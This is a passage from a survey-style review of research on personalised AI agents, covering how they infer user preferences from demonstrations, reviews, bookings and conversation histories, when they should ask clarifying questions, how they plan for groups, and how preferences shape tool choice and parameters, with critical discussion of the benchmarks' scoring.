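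GPT-5.5's average combines very different results on the two kinds of task. Without observations of the user, its accuracy on ordering fell from 78.01% to 18.71%, so nearly everything it knew about ordering came from watching the user. On placement, it fell only from 92.48% to 82.01%. GPT-5.5 could usually tell where a user keeps things without having seen that user, because most of the simulated users keep things where most people would. High placement scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can learn about an individual. Unusual preferences, such as keeping fruit on the bed, are a better test. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a benchmark whose simulated users have deliberately unconventional preferences, so a model can't rely on common sense to answer correctly.

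The accuracy figures above come from cases in which the new scene differs from the demonstrations. The agent did better when it stayed in the same room with the same objects, especially on ordering. Gemini named 68.21% of ordering preferences correctly in the familiar room and 52.10% in a new one, while GPT-5.5 fell from 86.90% to 78.01%. Xu and colleagues conclude that models working from video partly tie a preference to the room where it was demonstrated, and that a preference expressed in words transfers better to a new room. The comparison only partly supports this, because GPT-5.5 was given no video and still lost nine points. EILEV, which works from video, lost only five, though from a much lower starting point.

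More demonstrations generally helped, but with diminishing returns, and five sometimes left EILEV worse off than three.

### The case for inference as the bottleneck

From these results, Xu and colleagues argue that agents fail mainly because they can't work out the preference, and much less because they can't plan. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The models understand the request. All the language models satisfied its literal meaning more than 95% of the time.
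2. The strongest models plan placement tasks almost perfectly when they have the true preference.
3. The same models do much worse when they must get that preference from demonstrations, and nothing about the planner has changed.
4. The extra error must therefore come from inferring the preference.

The first premise is safe but establishes little, because a plan satisfies the literal request as long as it deals with the right object. The second premise is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It is false for Llama 3 8B and EILEV, which made most of their mistakes even when given the true preference, so weak planners like these gain little from knowing the user's preferences.

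The third premise needs more care, because the prompts changed along with the source of the preference. The prompt for direct planning never mentions preferences, while the prompt for stating one lists all the possible preferences to choose from. Xu and colleagues partly address this by adding a condition in which the agent must consider the user's preference silently and write only the plan. That instruction alone cut Gemini's placement error from 8.72 to 4.56, close to the 4.28 it reached by stating the preference. It cut Gemini's ordering error from 24.51 to 15.73, compared with about 12 when Gemini stated the preference. For Llama 3 8B, stating the preference was slightly worse on placement than considering it silently.

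Nearly half of Gemini's error on placement tasks disappeared when the prompt included an instruction to think about the user. Gemini could already infer many of these preferences but didn't do so without the instruction. Only the remaining error, from 4.56 down to 0.16, reflects preferences that it inferred wrongly or failed to apply even with the instruction. Both kinds of error count as failures of inference under the researchers' definition, but an app developer could fix the first with one line in a prompt.

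The argument is weakest for the ordering tasks. After Gemini stated its inferred preference, its ordering plans needed 12.57 corrections on average. Replacing that preference with the true one removed only 2.33 of them, so about four-fifths of the remaining error did not come from inference. That share was 84% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 78% for GPT-5.5 and 66% for Claude Opus 4.7. But on placement tasks, the true preference removed 96% of Gemini's remaining error.

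One explanation is that these models struggle to turn a correct rule into a 36-step plan. Another is that the scoring is too strict. The benchmark compares each plan with a single correct sequence generated by a rule-based planner, and on these tasks it enforces the order of steps. An agent that cleans before it cooks, as the user likes, could still lose points for fetching the sponge before the spray. The scores give some support to this second explanation. When given the true preference, the four strongest models scored between 9.17 and 10.24, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 10.31 in the earlier round. Models have become much better at planning since then, so the small change in scores may reflect a floor set by the test. Gemini also named the wrong preference in nearly half of the ordering cases, so one would expect being given the right one to help it more than it did.

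*AdaptArena* also tests the argument, this time with web agents. An agent has to find the one past browsing session that reveals the relevant preference and then complete a task on a website. Agents given the true preference succeeded in 82.92% of tasks, while the best agent that had to infer it succeeded in 15.62%. This 67-point gap is stronger evidence than the household results that agents have trouble inferring preferences. But about one task in six failed even with the true preference, and agents that had inferred it correctly often failed later, while clicking through the site.

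The case that inference is the main bottleneck is therefore strong when a preference settles one choice, such as where to put the fruit, but weaker when it shapes the whole plan.

### Reviews

Household demonstrations are short, and all three are relevant to the task. Companies' records of their users are longer and messier. They include reviews, clicks, bookings, old conversations and past tool calls, each of which reveals preferences in a different way.

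Reviews have the advantage that real people wrote them and often gave reasons. In *Personal Travel Solver*, Shao, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined the TravelPlanner benchmark with Google Maps reviews to make a dataset called RealTravel. They selected the 1,155 users who had written the most reviews and gave each a computer-generated request, such as a three-day trip to Atlanta for at most $1,500 with a private room. The request contains the hard constraints, but the agent has to infer the soft preferences from the reviews.

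Their system, the Personal Travel Solver, works in five steps:

1. A language model turns the request into structured fields, such as the budget and dates.
2. A search finds flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions that fit.
3. A language model reads the user's 25 most substantial reviews and lists what the user liked and disliked. It drops passing matters such as the weather, merges duplicates such as "overpriced" and "expensive", and keeps up to five likes and five dislikes.
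4. A recommendation model keeps the 50 places that best match the user.
5. A solver, a program that searches for the best combination under fixed rules, puts the trip together.

The solver gives each attraction j a score:

score_j = 10 Σ_{k∈L} a_jk + 20 Σ_{k∈D} (1 − a_jk)

L is the list of likes and D is the list of dislikes. a_jk is 1 if attraction j has feature k, and 0 if it doesn't. An attraction earns 10 points for each liked feature it has and 20 for each disliked feature it lacks, because Shao and colleagues expect a bad experience to matter more than missing a good one.

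The weights can lead the solver to choose an attraction with nothing the user likes. For a user with five likes and five dislikes, a busy zoo with all five liked features and three disliked ones scores 50 + 40 = 90. A small square with none of either scores 0 + 100 = 100, so the solver favours the square. Ben, who would put up with a queue and a bad café to see something exciting, might get a dull weekend. The scores also cover only attractions. In the solver's formulas, the choice among the remaining hotels and restaurants depends only on the user's requests and on cost, not on what the user's reviews revealed.

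With GPT-4o, the system met every requirement in 96.6% of 1,000 test requests. Without the solver, GPT-4o met them all in at most 0.4%, whichever of four prompting methods it used. These figures cover stated requirements and common-sense ones, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant twice. To test the inferred preferences, Shao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of plans and choose the one that suited the user better. It chose the system's plans more often when the system included the steps that read the reviews and ranked the places.

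However, the judge relied partly on a profile built from the same lists of likes and dislikes that the solver had used. If the language model misread a review, the mistake would affect both the solver and the judge, and the plan would still win. A stricter test would hide some of each user's reviews and check whether the plan favours places the user later praised. Shao and colleagues say that human evaluation is still essential.

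### Clicks, favourites and bookings

Most people write few reviews, but everyone who uses a travel app leaves a record of clicks and bookings. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can plan a trip from such a record. The agent receives a record of past actions and a plain request, such as one for a three-day trip to Beijing. It can search about 80,600 real hotels, restaurants, attractions and entertainment venues in 24 Chinese cities.

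Cheng and colleagues used real places and requests but simulated the users' activity records. They took 14 common kinds of preference, including hotel class, cuisine and tolerance for walking, from the logs of a large Chinese travel platform and combined them into profiles. Gemini 3 Flash then played each user, clicking on places, saving some as favourites and booking a few. An easy record has about 14 actions and one type of preference, while a hard one has about 67 actions, four types of preference and more noise.

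The noise is confined to clicks. The simulated users sometimes click on places that don't suit them, but they save and book only places that do. An agent could therefore avoid being misled by ignoring clicks and using only bookings and favourites. Real bookings are less reliable, because people also book for others or take the last room in town.

Even so, the agents did very badly. A plan passes only if it meets all 32 constraints that apply. Ten of these concern the user's preferences, and the rest concern format and common sense, such as including three meals a day and leaving no gap longer than two hours. GPT-4.1 passed 2.2% of the easy tasks and 0.5% of the hard ones. The researchers trained their own agent, a Qwen3-14B model, by rewarding good plans, and it passed 7.3% of the easy tasks and 5.0% of the hard ones.

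Preferences explain only part of these failures. On easy tasks, 17.7% of GPT-4.1's plans met all the preference constraints, but only 2.2% met all the common-sense ones, so ordinary planning was the bigger problem. On hard tasks, only 0.5% met all the preference constraints and 3.1% met all the common-sense ones, so preferences were the bigger problem. The agent was never given the true preferences, so it's unclear how many of the preference failures came from misreading the record.

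In one example from the study, the agent inferred the user's preference correctly but still failed the task. The user had booked luxury hotels before, and the agent, using a standard method that makes one tool call at a time, filtered its first hotel search for five stars. By its twentieth step it was searching for Beijing hotels again with no filter, and it ran out of turns before producing a plan.

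The scoring method matters a great deal here too. When a language model judged the hard plans more flexibly, the trained agent's pass rate rose from 5.0% to 74.3%, and GPT-4.1's from 0.5% to 28.2%. The trained agent leads under both methods, but it appears nearly useless under the stricter one and fairly good under the more flexible one.

Training an agent on examples of good plans was not enough to fit its plans to users. Cheng and colleagues found that this training raised Qwen3-14B's score on common sense, which is the same for everyone, but on hard tasks only 0.3% of its plans met all the user's preferences, compared with 5.0% for the agent trained by reward. Learning from examples can work when there is a single preference to learn. In *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark of 312 simulated robot tasks, current robot-control models struggled to follow preferences without extra training but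 could learn them from demonstrations.

### Long conversations

Months of using an assistant leave a different sort of record, mostly conversation, in which useful evidence is rare. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces IBA-Bench, which tests agents on this kind of record. Its 6,962 tasks cover nine domains, from writing and work to transport and medical services. GPT-5.1 wrote the histories for 400 invented people, and on average only one exchange in a hundred is relevant to the task.

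The histories contain both lasting traits and temporary states, which can conflict. For example, a user who loves spicy food might ask the agent to order dinner just after having a wisdom tooth out. According to Song and colleagues, current agents typically order something spicy, even though they can recall the extraction when asked about it. A search for past messages similar to a dinner order may well miss one about a dentist.

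Some tasks require a piece of writing or a plan, while 2,280 require a tool call, such as a food order with the cuisine and price filled in. Each task has hidden requirements, and the score is the average share of them that the agent meets. For example, a user who wants to gain muscle needs a diet plan with about 300 extra calories a day, at most 20% of calories from fat, and breakfast every day. A plan that misses only the fat limit scores 0.67. In *Behavior2Trip*, a plan that misses one requirement fails, so scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

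The simplest method retrieves the three passages most similar to the request and gives them to the model. With this method, GPT-5-mini scored 70.1, GPT-5.1 scored 69.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.9. General-purpose agents did no better; Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 62.9. The researchers' own system, IBA-Agent, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score to 78.8, and to 81.9 when the model could choose which of the system's tools to call.

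IBA-Agent searches the history in several ways at once, looking for the user's style, preferred formats, trade-offs, complaints and habits. It then extracts the preferences relevant to the task and plans how to apply them before producing the answer. In a test on 1,000 tasks, removing the broader search lowered the score by 8.3 points, more than removing any other part. Replacing the final step with the simpler method lowered it by 5.5 points.

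These scores depend heavily on the judge model. GPT-5.1's score ranged from 59.8 to 76.7 across three judges, although IBA-Agent scored higher than the simple method with all three.

The preferences in IBA-Bench are also more explicit than its name (short for implicit behavioural alignment) suggests. In a typical history, the user asks for a document, gets a draft and corrects it over several turns. IBA-Agent's filter gives such a correction three or four points, a direct statement of preference two, and a pattern of behaviour one, and it keeps passages that score at least five. It is therefore likely to discard a passage that shows only a habit. If Ana once told an assistant to shorten a report, the agent infers only that she would want the same again, which is a much smaller step than working out from her bookings that she tires easily.

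Song and colleagues found that every model did better when asked about a user's preferences than when it had to act on them. They call this a knowledge-to-action gap, and it seems to contradict the argument that inference is the bottleneck. The agents in Preference-based Planning, by contrast, made almost no mistakes on placement once they had the preference.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as inference. The household agents received only the correct preference alongside the instruction. A question about a user's preferences gives similar help, because it indicates what to look for. An agent asked to order dinner gets no such hint and must recognize that a visit to the dentist matters. In Xu and colleagues' formulas, recognizing this is still part of inferring the preference, since Ŝ depends on the current request.

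But some of the gap is a real failure to act. In one case, a user had switched from three meals a day to four, and even IBA-Agent wrote a diet plan with three. It correctly handled another user's new preference for articles that open with a personal story. Song and colleagues suggest that changing the whole structure is harder than making a local change. This fits the household results, where agents that had the right user preference did well at deciding where to put things but much worse at ordering a whole series of tasks.

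### What a record cannot settle

In the Beijing example from *Behavior2Trip*, the user had looked at several Hunan restaurants and booked one. The trained agent noted that the user liked spicy food and planned lunch at a Chongqing hotpot restaurant. That choice suits a user who goes to Hunan restaurants for the chilli, but not one who grew up in Hunan and misses the cooking. The record fits both explanations equally well, so even a better model could not determine from it which one is true. Benchmarks with invented histories avoid this problem by starting from a known preference.

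Records from real people have no such answer key and are harder to collect. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) uses the daily traces of 42 real users, compared with 400 invented people in IBA-Bench. It covers 54 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which are much newer than the models in the travel and conversation studies.

An agent that can't tell what a user's history means could ask the user instead. Cheng and colleagues measured how many rounds of questions a history can replace. They withheld the history from an 8-billion-parameter version of their agent and let it improve its plan by talking with a user simulated by GPT-4.1. To do as well as it had with the history, the agent needed about two rounds of clarification on easy tasks, three on medium ones and five on hard ones. Without history or questions, almost none of its plans passed.

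Agents can't learn every preference from a user's history, though, and sometimes have to ask. The phone agents in *iPrefBench* had to judge whether a missing detail was in the user's activity history or whether only the user could supply it. They were better at carrying out actions than at fitting them to the user, and the gap was especially clear when they could get the detail only by asking.

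## Asking the user: when to seek a missing preference

*Elicitation* means learning a user's preferences by asking for them. An agent can infer a preference from evidence it already has, such as Ana's past bookings, but to elicit one it needs Ana to supply new evidence. The two skills overlap, because the agent must also interpret her answer. If she replies that she sleeps badly in cities, she probably wants a quiet room, even though she didn't mention hotels.

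### The price of a question

Suppose Ana's request leaves open whether she wants a hotel in the centre or on a quiet street. A question costs her some time and attention, and a wrong guess costs her a bad weekend. Let the question cost 1 and the wrong hotel 10 (both numbers are invented). If p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, acting at once has an expected cost of 10p, while asking costs 1. Asking therefore pays when

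10p > 1, or p > 0.1

If there is a 30% chance of a wrong guess, the expected loss from acting is 3, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 0.5, and asking wastes Ana's time. The agent can sometimes lower this chance without asking. In *Behavior2Trip*, Cheng and colleagues found that inferring preferences from past behaviour significantly reduced the need to question the user.

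This calculation holds only if the answer removes the risk of a mistake. Ana might reply "somewhere nice and handy", which leaves the agent with a 25% chance of being wrong. Asking then has an expected penalty of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, more than the 3 for acting at once. With these penalties, a question is worth asking only if the answer cuts the chance of a mistake by more than 10 percentage points.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. The value of a question q is

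VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

- b is the agent's current belief, which gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
- V(b) is the expected value of the best action the agent could take on that belief.
- y is a possible answer, and p(y | q, b) is the probability of getting it.
- b_y is the agent's belief after hearing that answer.

The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts without asking. In the example, V(b) is −3. A clear answer raises it to 0, so the question is worth 3. The vague answer raises it only to −2.5, so the question is then worth 0.5.

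Under this rule, the agent asks only when the answer could change its plan, not whenever it is unsure. If no room with a lake view fits Ana's $600 budget, there is no value in asking whether she would like one, even if the agent has no idea. An agent that asks until its confidence passes a fixed threshold also ignores how serious a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task. In one, the agent had seen a user choose flights five times and had to pick the best of three new ones. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the agents could ask only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the tests didn't cover vague free-text answers such as "somewhere nice and handy".

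### When the user can correct a mistake

The calculation changes again if Ana sees the hotel before the agent pays. Suppose making a correction counts as a loss of 1, the same as answering a question, and fixes the mistake. With a 30% chance of a wrong guess, showing her a hotel has an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 1 for asking, so the agent should propose one and let her object. This works only if she notices when a hotel is wrong. If she would miss half of the wrong ones, the expected loss is 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.65, and asking first is better again.

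In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present REVOIR, a method that accounts for possible user corrections when deciding whether to ask a question. It lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's reply to a question or a proposed answer, and compares the results. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, first with the agent's answer as final and then with a simulated user who could correct it. With Llama 3.1 8B, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections for REVOIR but increased it for every other method.

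They also tested REVOIR on household tasks, such as making breakfast for a user with hidden preferences like non-dairy milk. Using Llama 3.1 70B and examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of the preferences of users it had not seen before. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about six percentage points, so how well an agent uses the answers matters too.

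More thinking did not make ordinary agents better at deciding when to ask. On the factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked very little when its reasoning effort was set above low, and its answers did not steadily improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model put the extra effort into composing a better answer. An agent serving Ana could likewise argue more carefully for the wrong hotel instead of asking what she prefers.

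### Users who reveal a little at a time

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) tests whether agents ask enough. Its 471 test scenarios each cover at least two parts of a trip, such as a flight and a hotel. GPT-4o plays the user and gives only the basic details at first. It reveals a preference when the agent asks about something relevant, or volunteers one if the conversation makes no progress for several turns. It also expresses preferences indirectly, so a user who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule.

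For each part of the trip, the agent searches a prepared list and chooses one option. A right option meets all the user's preferences for that part, and the best option is the cheapest right option. The table gives the results as percentages. The first two columns show how many of the user's preferences the agent learned by asking and how many the user volunteered.

| Model | Found by asking | Volunteered | Right option | Best option |
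|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.1 | 3.3 | 36.1 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.9 | 5.9 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 31.8 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 12.9 | 21.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.0 | 9.0 | 21.1 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 10.2 | 20.9 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16.0 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.2 | 17.7 | 18.6 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 12.5 | 17.3 | 10.2 |
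| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 11.8 | 17.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 4.7 |

No model uncovered more than about a quarter of the preferences by asking. On average, the models chose a right option for a single part of a trip about 20% of the time, so trips with every part right were presumably rarer. Picking at random would also be right roughly a fifth of the time, because each list mixes a few right options with ten wrong ones and five irrelevant ones. Only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did clearly better than chance.

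Qian and colleagues also let the agents propose several options for each part and scored only the best one. GPT-4o then proposed a correct option 72.5% of the time, twice as often as before, but found only 13.1% of the preferences by asking. It improved by covering more of the list, without learning more about the user. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, since the agents often repeated themselves or drifted off the subject.

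Difficulty depended mainly on how many preferences the user had about the same thing. Four preferences about a hotel were harder to handle than two about a hotel and two about a flight. Claude Sonnet 4 found the most preferences but chose a right option less often than GPT-4o, so some agents ask well but fail to use the answers.

UserBench doesn't penalize questions, apart from a limit of 20 turns. An agent can ask Ana about a view she can't afford without lowering its score, so the scores mainly show whether agents ask too little and barely test for asking too much. Qian and colleagues rarely saw an agent delay its answer by continuing to ask questions.

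For TravelGym, a newer training environment based on UserBench, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, list scores of 0.574 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.554 for GPT-4.1, where 1 means the best option every time. The highest score in UserBench itself, with one choice per part, was GPT-4o's 0.329. Most of the rise must come from the change of set-up, because GPT-4o mini scored 0.166 in UserBench and 0.596 in TravelGym. Comparisons within TravelGym are safer. Cai and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B to deal with users, and its score rose from 0.277 to 0.615, above Gemini 3 Flash. Agents can evidently learn much of this skill from practice, at least with simulated users. None of these scores is for the strongest models of late 2026.

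### Asking, acting alone and declining

An agent must also recognise when it doesn't need to ask and when no answer would help. TravelBench tests both situations, as well as those where the agent should ask. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL in July 2026) describes how the benchmark was built from requests that people typed into Amap, Alibaba's map service, between August and November 2025. The requests include finding places, comparing routes and planning trips. The users' preferences also come from real data, with identifying details removed, but a language model invented other parts of their profiles, such as their families.

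The benchmark has three subtasks:

- 500 single-turn requests, which the agent should handle without asking anything.
- 500 multi-turn requests, where it needs more information from a user played by GPT-4.1.
- 100 unsolvable requests, which it should decline.

Agents have ten tools, including searches for places, trains and flights, a route planner and a weather forecast. The sandbox returns stored results from about 200,000 real tool calls. If a call is not in the store, a language model writes a result based on the eight most similar stored calls.

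Cheng and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 three times each on every solvable request to decide which ones needed a question. A request counted as multi-turn if the agent asked something in all six runs, and as single-turn if it asked nothing in at least four. The benchmark's standard for when to ask is therefore based on the behavior of two models, but human annotators agreed with the label for 95 of 100 multi-turn requests and 97 of 100 single-turn ones.

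A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the first two subtasks, and the researchers deducted marks for faulty tool calls. In multi-turn conversations, the judge also considered whether the agent's questions were necessary and useful. For unsolvable requests, the score is the percentage that the agent declined in its first reply. These are the scores of the larger models:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Unsolvable | Average |
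|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 82.6 | 62.6 | 83.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.8 | 71.3 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 77.3 | 71.8 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.3 | 82.8 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2 (0925) | 61.6 | 50.0 | 94.0 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 35.7 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 68.1 | 66.8 | 52.7 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 35.0 | 57.2 |

The averages leave out large differences. DeepSeek-R1 did well working alone, but its score fell by more than half when it had to talk to the user. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on both kinds of solvable request but tried to carry out almost half of the unsolvable ones. Kimi K2 (0925) had the reverse problem.

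An agent that can do very little may also score high on declining requests. Llama 3.2 3B declined 90.3% of the unsolvable requests but scored below 6 on each of the other subtasks. Every request in the third subtask is unsolvable, so an agent that refused everything would get full marks there.

Some of these requests are also unsolvable only because of the test's rules. An agent with no reminder tool clearly can't set a reminder, but the category also includes requests that lack essential information, such as "find something on the way" from a user who has not given a route. A real assistant could ask where the user is going, and by the calculation for Ana, that question would be well worth asking.

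### Several travellers, one plan

Suppose Ana and Ben decide to go to Chicago together. The agent now has to discover two sets of preferences, and even if it finds them all, there may be no plan that suits both people. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 650 tasks for groups of two to six. The agent talks to the simulated users in a group chat, and 77.4% of the tasks contain at least one conflict between users.

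Each user has about 23 preferences and reveals one to three in an opening message. After that, users speak only when the agent addresses them, when something goes against a strong preference, or when they have a factual question. They never say how many points a preference is worth, so the agent has to judge from their tone whether, for example, Ben insists on the blues club or would merely enjoy it. The agent can ask someone to compromise, though some users refuse and nobody compromises more than twice. It can also split the group for part of a day.

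The benchmark scores the plan for each user i, after any compromises. Granting a strong wish adds 2 points and granting a mild one adds 1. Violating a strong objection subtracts 2 and violating a mild one subtracts 1. The total for that user is u_i, and the group's benefit is

GU = (1/N) (Σ_i u_i − Σ_e (K_e − 1))

where N is the number of users and K_e is the number of subgroups in split e. Splitting the group in two therefore costs one point. Fairness compares the users who did worst and best:

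GF = 100 × min_i u_i / max_i u_i

The following invented scores show how the two measures can disagree.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Benefit | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed days and late nights | 2 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| A slower weekend | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 83 |
| Separate Saturday evenings | 6 | 8 | 6.5 | 75 |

The packed weekend has more total benefit than the slow one, but nearly all of it goes to Ben. Separate evenings have the most total benefit, even after the penalty, and are almost as fair as the slow weekend.

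Both measures can give odd results. A plan loses only 2 points for exceeding Ana's budget, so one she can't afford could still score highest by adding a sight that both travellers insist on seeing. Her budget should be a hard constraint that rules that plan out. The fairness score also depends on how many wishes each person has. If Ana has three strong wishes and Ben has ten, a plan that grants all of them gives Ana 6 points and Ben 20, for a fairness score of only 30.

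Cheng and colleagues tested nine models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest benefit, 10.47, and the highest fairness, 54.2. It found 64% of the users' preferences, while none of the others found more than 31%. GPT-5.1 ranked second for the quality of its process, which a model judge rated at 85.2 out of 100, but its plans ranked only fifth on benefit to the users, at 7.21.

The agents' main mistake was to plan around conflicts without trying to resolve them. Across four of the models, 67% of tasks ended without a successful compromise. Often the agent hadn't asked enough questions to discover the conflict, though it usually had rounds left to ask more. The limit was 15 to 25 rounds, depending on difficulty, but Qwen3.6-Max used an average of 2.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 7.3.

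Fairness fell from about 75 for groups of two to about 35 for groups of six, and the share of preferences that DeepSeek-V4-Pro discovered fell from 76% to 57%. Part of the drop in fairness is expected even if the agent plans just as well, because the gap between the best and worst scores tends to widen as more people join. This effect does not explain the drop in discovered preferences.

At most 12% of any model's plans passed all nine checks of whether the trip would work in practice. By far the most common fault was a missing taxi ride, walk or other local journey between two stops. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans had over 20 such gaps each on average. Most travellers could fill these in themselves, so the pass rate is a poor measure of whether a plan suited the group.

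The agent also gets only one chance to present a plan, a restriction that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. A real group would look at a draft and say what they disliked, which may be the easiest way to learn preferences that are hard to draw out by questioning.

### Whether simulated users are too easy

All of these tests use language models as users, which may answer more readily and consistently than people do. Qian and colleagues designed UserBench around the observation that people often make a request before they have worked out what they want. Yet their simulated users have every preference fixed from the start and merely withhold it. A real person in Ana's place may not know whether she minds a shared bathroom until she sees the price difference. If the agent asked her earlier, she would spend effort on an answer she might later reverse. The tests are therefore largely built on the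 assumption that a user's answer is final.

Simulated users don't always follow their scripts. Cai and colleagues warn that they can drift out of character, change their intentions or reveal information too early. Revealing information early makes an agent look better at asking than it is, and changing intentions can make a good agent fail. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against human judgment, people agreed with it about accepting the agent's answer in 72 of 89 cases.

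Simulated users are sometimes less forthcoming than real people. If an agent asks Ana what she wants from a hotel, she will probably mention the lift, the noise and the price at once. A UserBench user hints at one preference, and the users in GroupTravelBench may not volunteer any. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced TravelGym, reports that its trained models could do better with real people than with simulated ones, because people offered helpful guidance. Low scores in these tests may therefore underestimate how much an agent would learn from a cooperative person.

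The objection applies most strongly to patience. A simulated user doesn't get bored by the tenth question or abandon the app, so the tests can't measure how much a question burdens a real user. For the household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for each question at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. Asking therefore improves the score if it raises satisfaction by more than a twentieth of a percentage point. In Ana's case, the penalty for a question is a tenth of the penalty for a wrong hotel, but that figure is invented too. An agent that has learned when to ask under one penalty may ask a real user far too much or too little.

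## Choosing tools and filling in their parameters for a particular user

After an agent infers a user's preference or asks about it, the preference helps the user only if it changes a tool call. Suppose Ana asks for a dinner reservation on Saturday, and the agent can use three booking services that all cover the same restaurants. It has to choose one and then fill in parameters such as cuisine, price range and number of seats.

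A user's preference can affect which tool the agent chooses or how it fills in the parameters. If Ana often cancels at the last minute and only one service allows that, she has a reason to prefer that service. Her diet and budget affect only the parameters. The distinction depends partly on how developers have built the software, because if a service has a "free cancellation" filter, the agent can handle her need to cancel as a parameter instead.

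Research on choosing tools and parameters for a particular user is recent. Hao, Cao and colleagues (2025) observed that most benchmarks tested either personalised text or tool use, but not both.

### Scoring the two decisions separately

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs*, give each decision a definition. A user u has a *tool preference* when

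t₁ ≻_(u,q₁) t₂ and t₂ ≻_(u,q₂) t₁

Here t₁ and t₂ are tools that can each handle both requests, q₁ and q₂, and ≻ means the user prefers the tool on the left for that request. The same person may want to buy a laptop from a shop with good repairs and washing powder from one with fast delivery. An agent that has learned only which shop the user likes best will choose the wrong shop for one of these purchases.

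A *profile-dependent query* is a request whose correct tool call contains a value that is in the user's profile but not in the request. For example, someone who orders a hamburger without giving an address expects the agent to know where to send it.

Huang and colleagues' benchmark, PTBench, has 1,083 human-checked requests in shopping, takeaway food, entertainment, work and travel. Each area has three competing platforms with 24 tools apiece. The agent has to work out which platform the user prefers from basic facts about them and a record of their past behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right platform 58.3% of the time and GPT-4-turbo 54.8%, compared with a third for random guessing. GPT-4-turbo correctly filled in 81.2% of the parameter values that came from the request, but only 68.3% of those that came from the user's profile.

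GPT-4-turbo got every part of a call right 18.5% of the time, the highest rate among the six large models tested without extra training. It had also generated the benchmark's data, which may have given it an advantage. Its accuracy was 54.8% on the platform and 35.2% on the values in a call. If mistakes about the two occurred independently, about 19% of calls would be right on both, which is close to the actual figure.

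The right tool call can also depend on the user's circumstances. *ToolSpectrum* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 1,000 tasks that involved a user profile, an environment or both. The environment includes the weather, the network connection and the rules of each app. A thunderstorm, for example, might make a train ticket a better choice than a flight. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing entries. For the choice of app, GPT-4o scored 0.80 with only a profile to consider, 0.81 with only an environment, and 0.32 with both. For optional parameters, where most of the personal detail goes, it scored 0.52, 0.50 and 0.45 in the same three conditions.

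Cheng and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine the two kinds of information. That may be true, but something in the test itself may have made the drop in scores larger, because six quite different models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, all scored between 0.30 and 0.32 on the choice of app in the combined tasks. One possible cause is the app rules, which require an agent to refuse any request that breaks them. In a sample of 100 of GPT-4o's errors, 31 came from failing to apply such a rule. Some of these rules also have little to do with what the user wants. One steers people with a high body mass index away from sugary and fatty food, so an agent that buys such a user the biscuits they asked for may lose marks.

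### Telling apart tools that do the same job

PTBench has 15 platforms, but an agent connected to a large marketplace may find many more tools that do the same job. *PEToolLLM* (Xu, Li and colleagues, February 2025) introduced PEToolBench, a benchmark for this situation. It has 7,454 real tools in 46 categories, taken from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish tools for other software to use.

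Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two descriptions of each tool, one of its function, such as searching for articles, and one of its other attributes, such as ease of use or which other products it works with. They grouped tools with similar functions and kept only groups in which every tool took the same inputs and returned the same kind of output. Tools within a group differ only in their other attributes, so only those can give a user a reason to prefer one.

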